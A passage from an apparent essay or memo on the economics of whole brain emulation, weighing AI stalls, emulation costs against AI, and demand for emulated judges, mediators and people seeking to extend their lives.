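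Commenters on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* disagree about how much AI development could be restrained. One thinks an indefinite halt would require shutting down basic AI research worldwide. He notes that anybody may still legally look for cheaper ways to enrich uranium, and that American export controls on an algorithm failed both in practice and in court. He also expects researchers working on other kinds of AI to present their work as the safe alternative to language models. His opponent accepts that nobody can stop people from thinking, but believes treaties, professional norms and social stigma could still delay AI considerably. A long delay might give emulation enough time to be developed.

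### What if AI stops improving?

AI progress might also stall on its own before AI can do everything people do. Hanson's old argument for investing in emulated workers would then apply again.

The stall would have to last a long time. Without much more capable AI to help, a human emulation is probably decades away. Emulations would also have to become cheaper than living employees, and at present they would cost 40 to 200 times as much. If the price of computing halved every three years, for example, closing that gap would take 16 to 23 years. Both changes could happen during a stall of several decades, which could produce something like the emulation economy Hanson imagined.

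How well emulations could compete would depend on why AI had stalled. If chips had stopped getting cheaper, emulations would stay expensive too. They would do best if computing kept improving and AI researchers had run out of ideas. But a team that could emulate a whole person would presumably understand how neurons learn, and might well supply the ideas that AI researchers were missing, which could end the stall just as emulations became useful.

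A shorter stall would help only if AI got stuck at a fairly precise level, able to make emulation much easier but not to do the emulations' jobs. This is unlikely, according to the memo, because there is no apparent reason for progress to stop at about that point. Nothing in AI's recent record suggests that it will.

### When only a person will do

In his talk at the 2023 workshop, summarised by Foresight Institute, Jacob Cannell distinguished emulating people as workers from emulating them so they can go on living. He argued that emulated workers make economic sense only if scanning and running them costs no more than building and running equally capable AI. This cost comparison matters much less to someone who wants to avoid dying.

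For some jobs, customers or the law may insist on a human being. A defendant may want a human judge, for example, even if an AI would reach the same verdict. But a living judge with good AI tools could do the job for about $200 an hour, so the memo argues that adding emulations to courts or oversight boards would add very little legitimacy. It also argues that although an emulation's familiar human limits might make it safer, engineers could more easily build such limits into an AI.

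An emulation may not satisfy people who insist on a human, either. A patient who dislikes talking to software about her marriage may still dislike it when the software is an emulation of a human therapist. Patients who don't mind talking to software can use an ordinary AI for a tiny fraction of the price.

Demand is easier to imagine when people want someone in particular. Suppose both sides in a long conflict trust one mediator, who can't attend every negotiation. Copies of her could, and no AI has her history with the people involved. Both sides would have to believe the copies were accurate and still shared her judgement. They might also have to treat the copies as people. Robert Long told the workshop that emulations are an easier case for moral concern than other kinds of AI because they have so much in common with us. If the law treated the copies as people, they could refuse the work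 or ask for a salary.

People who want to continue their own lives have the best reason to choose emulation, because no other AI would be a substitute, however intelligent or cheap. Nobody knows how many of them would pay. At $40,000 an hour, a year of life in real time would cost about $350 million, and even if the price fell a thousandfold, a year would still cost $350,000. Running the emulation more slowly wouldn't save much with the design described earlier, because most of the chips are there to hold its memory.

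Pausing an emulation would be far cheaper than running it. At about $20 a month per terabyte, a typical price for cloud storage, storing two petabytes costs $40,000 a month, the same as running the emulation for an hour. Someone who couldn't afford to live as an emulation immediately could wait for the price of computing to fall, as long as somebody kept paying for the storage.
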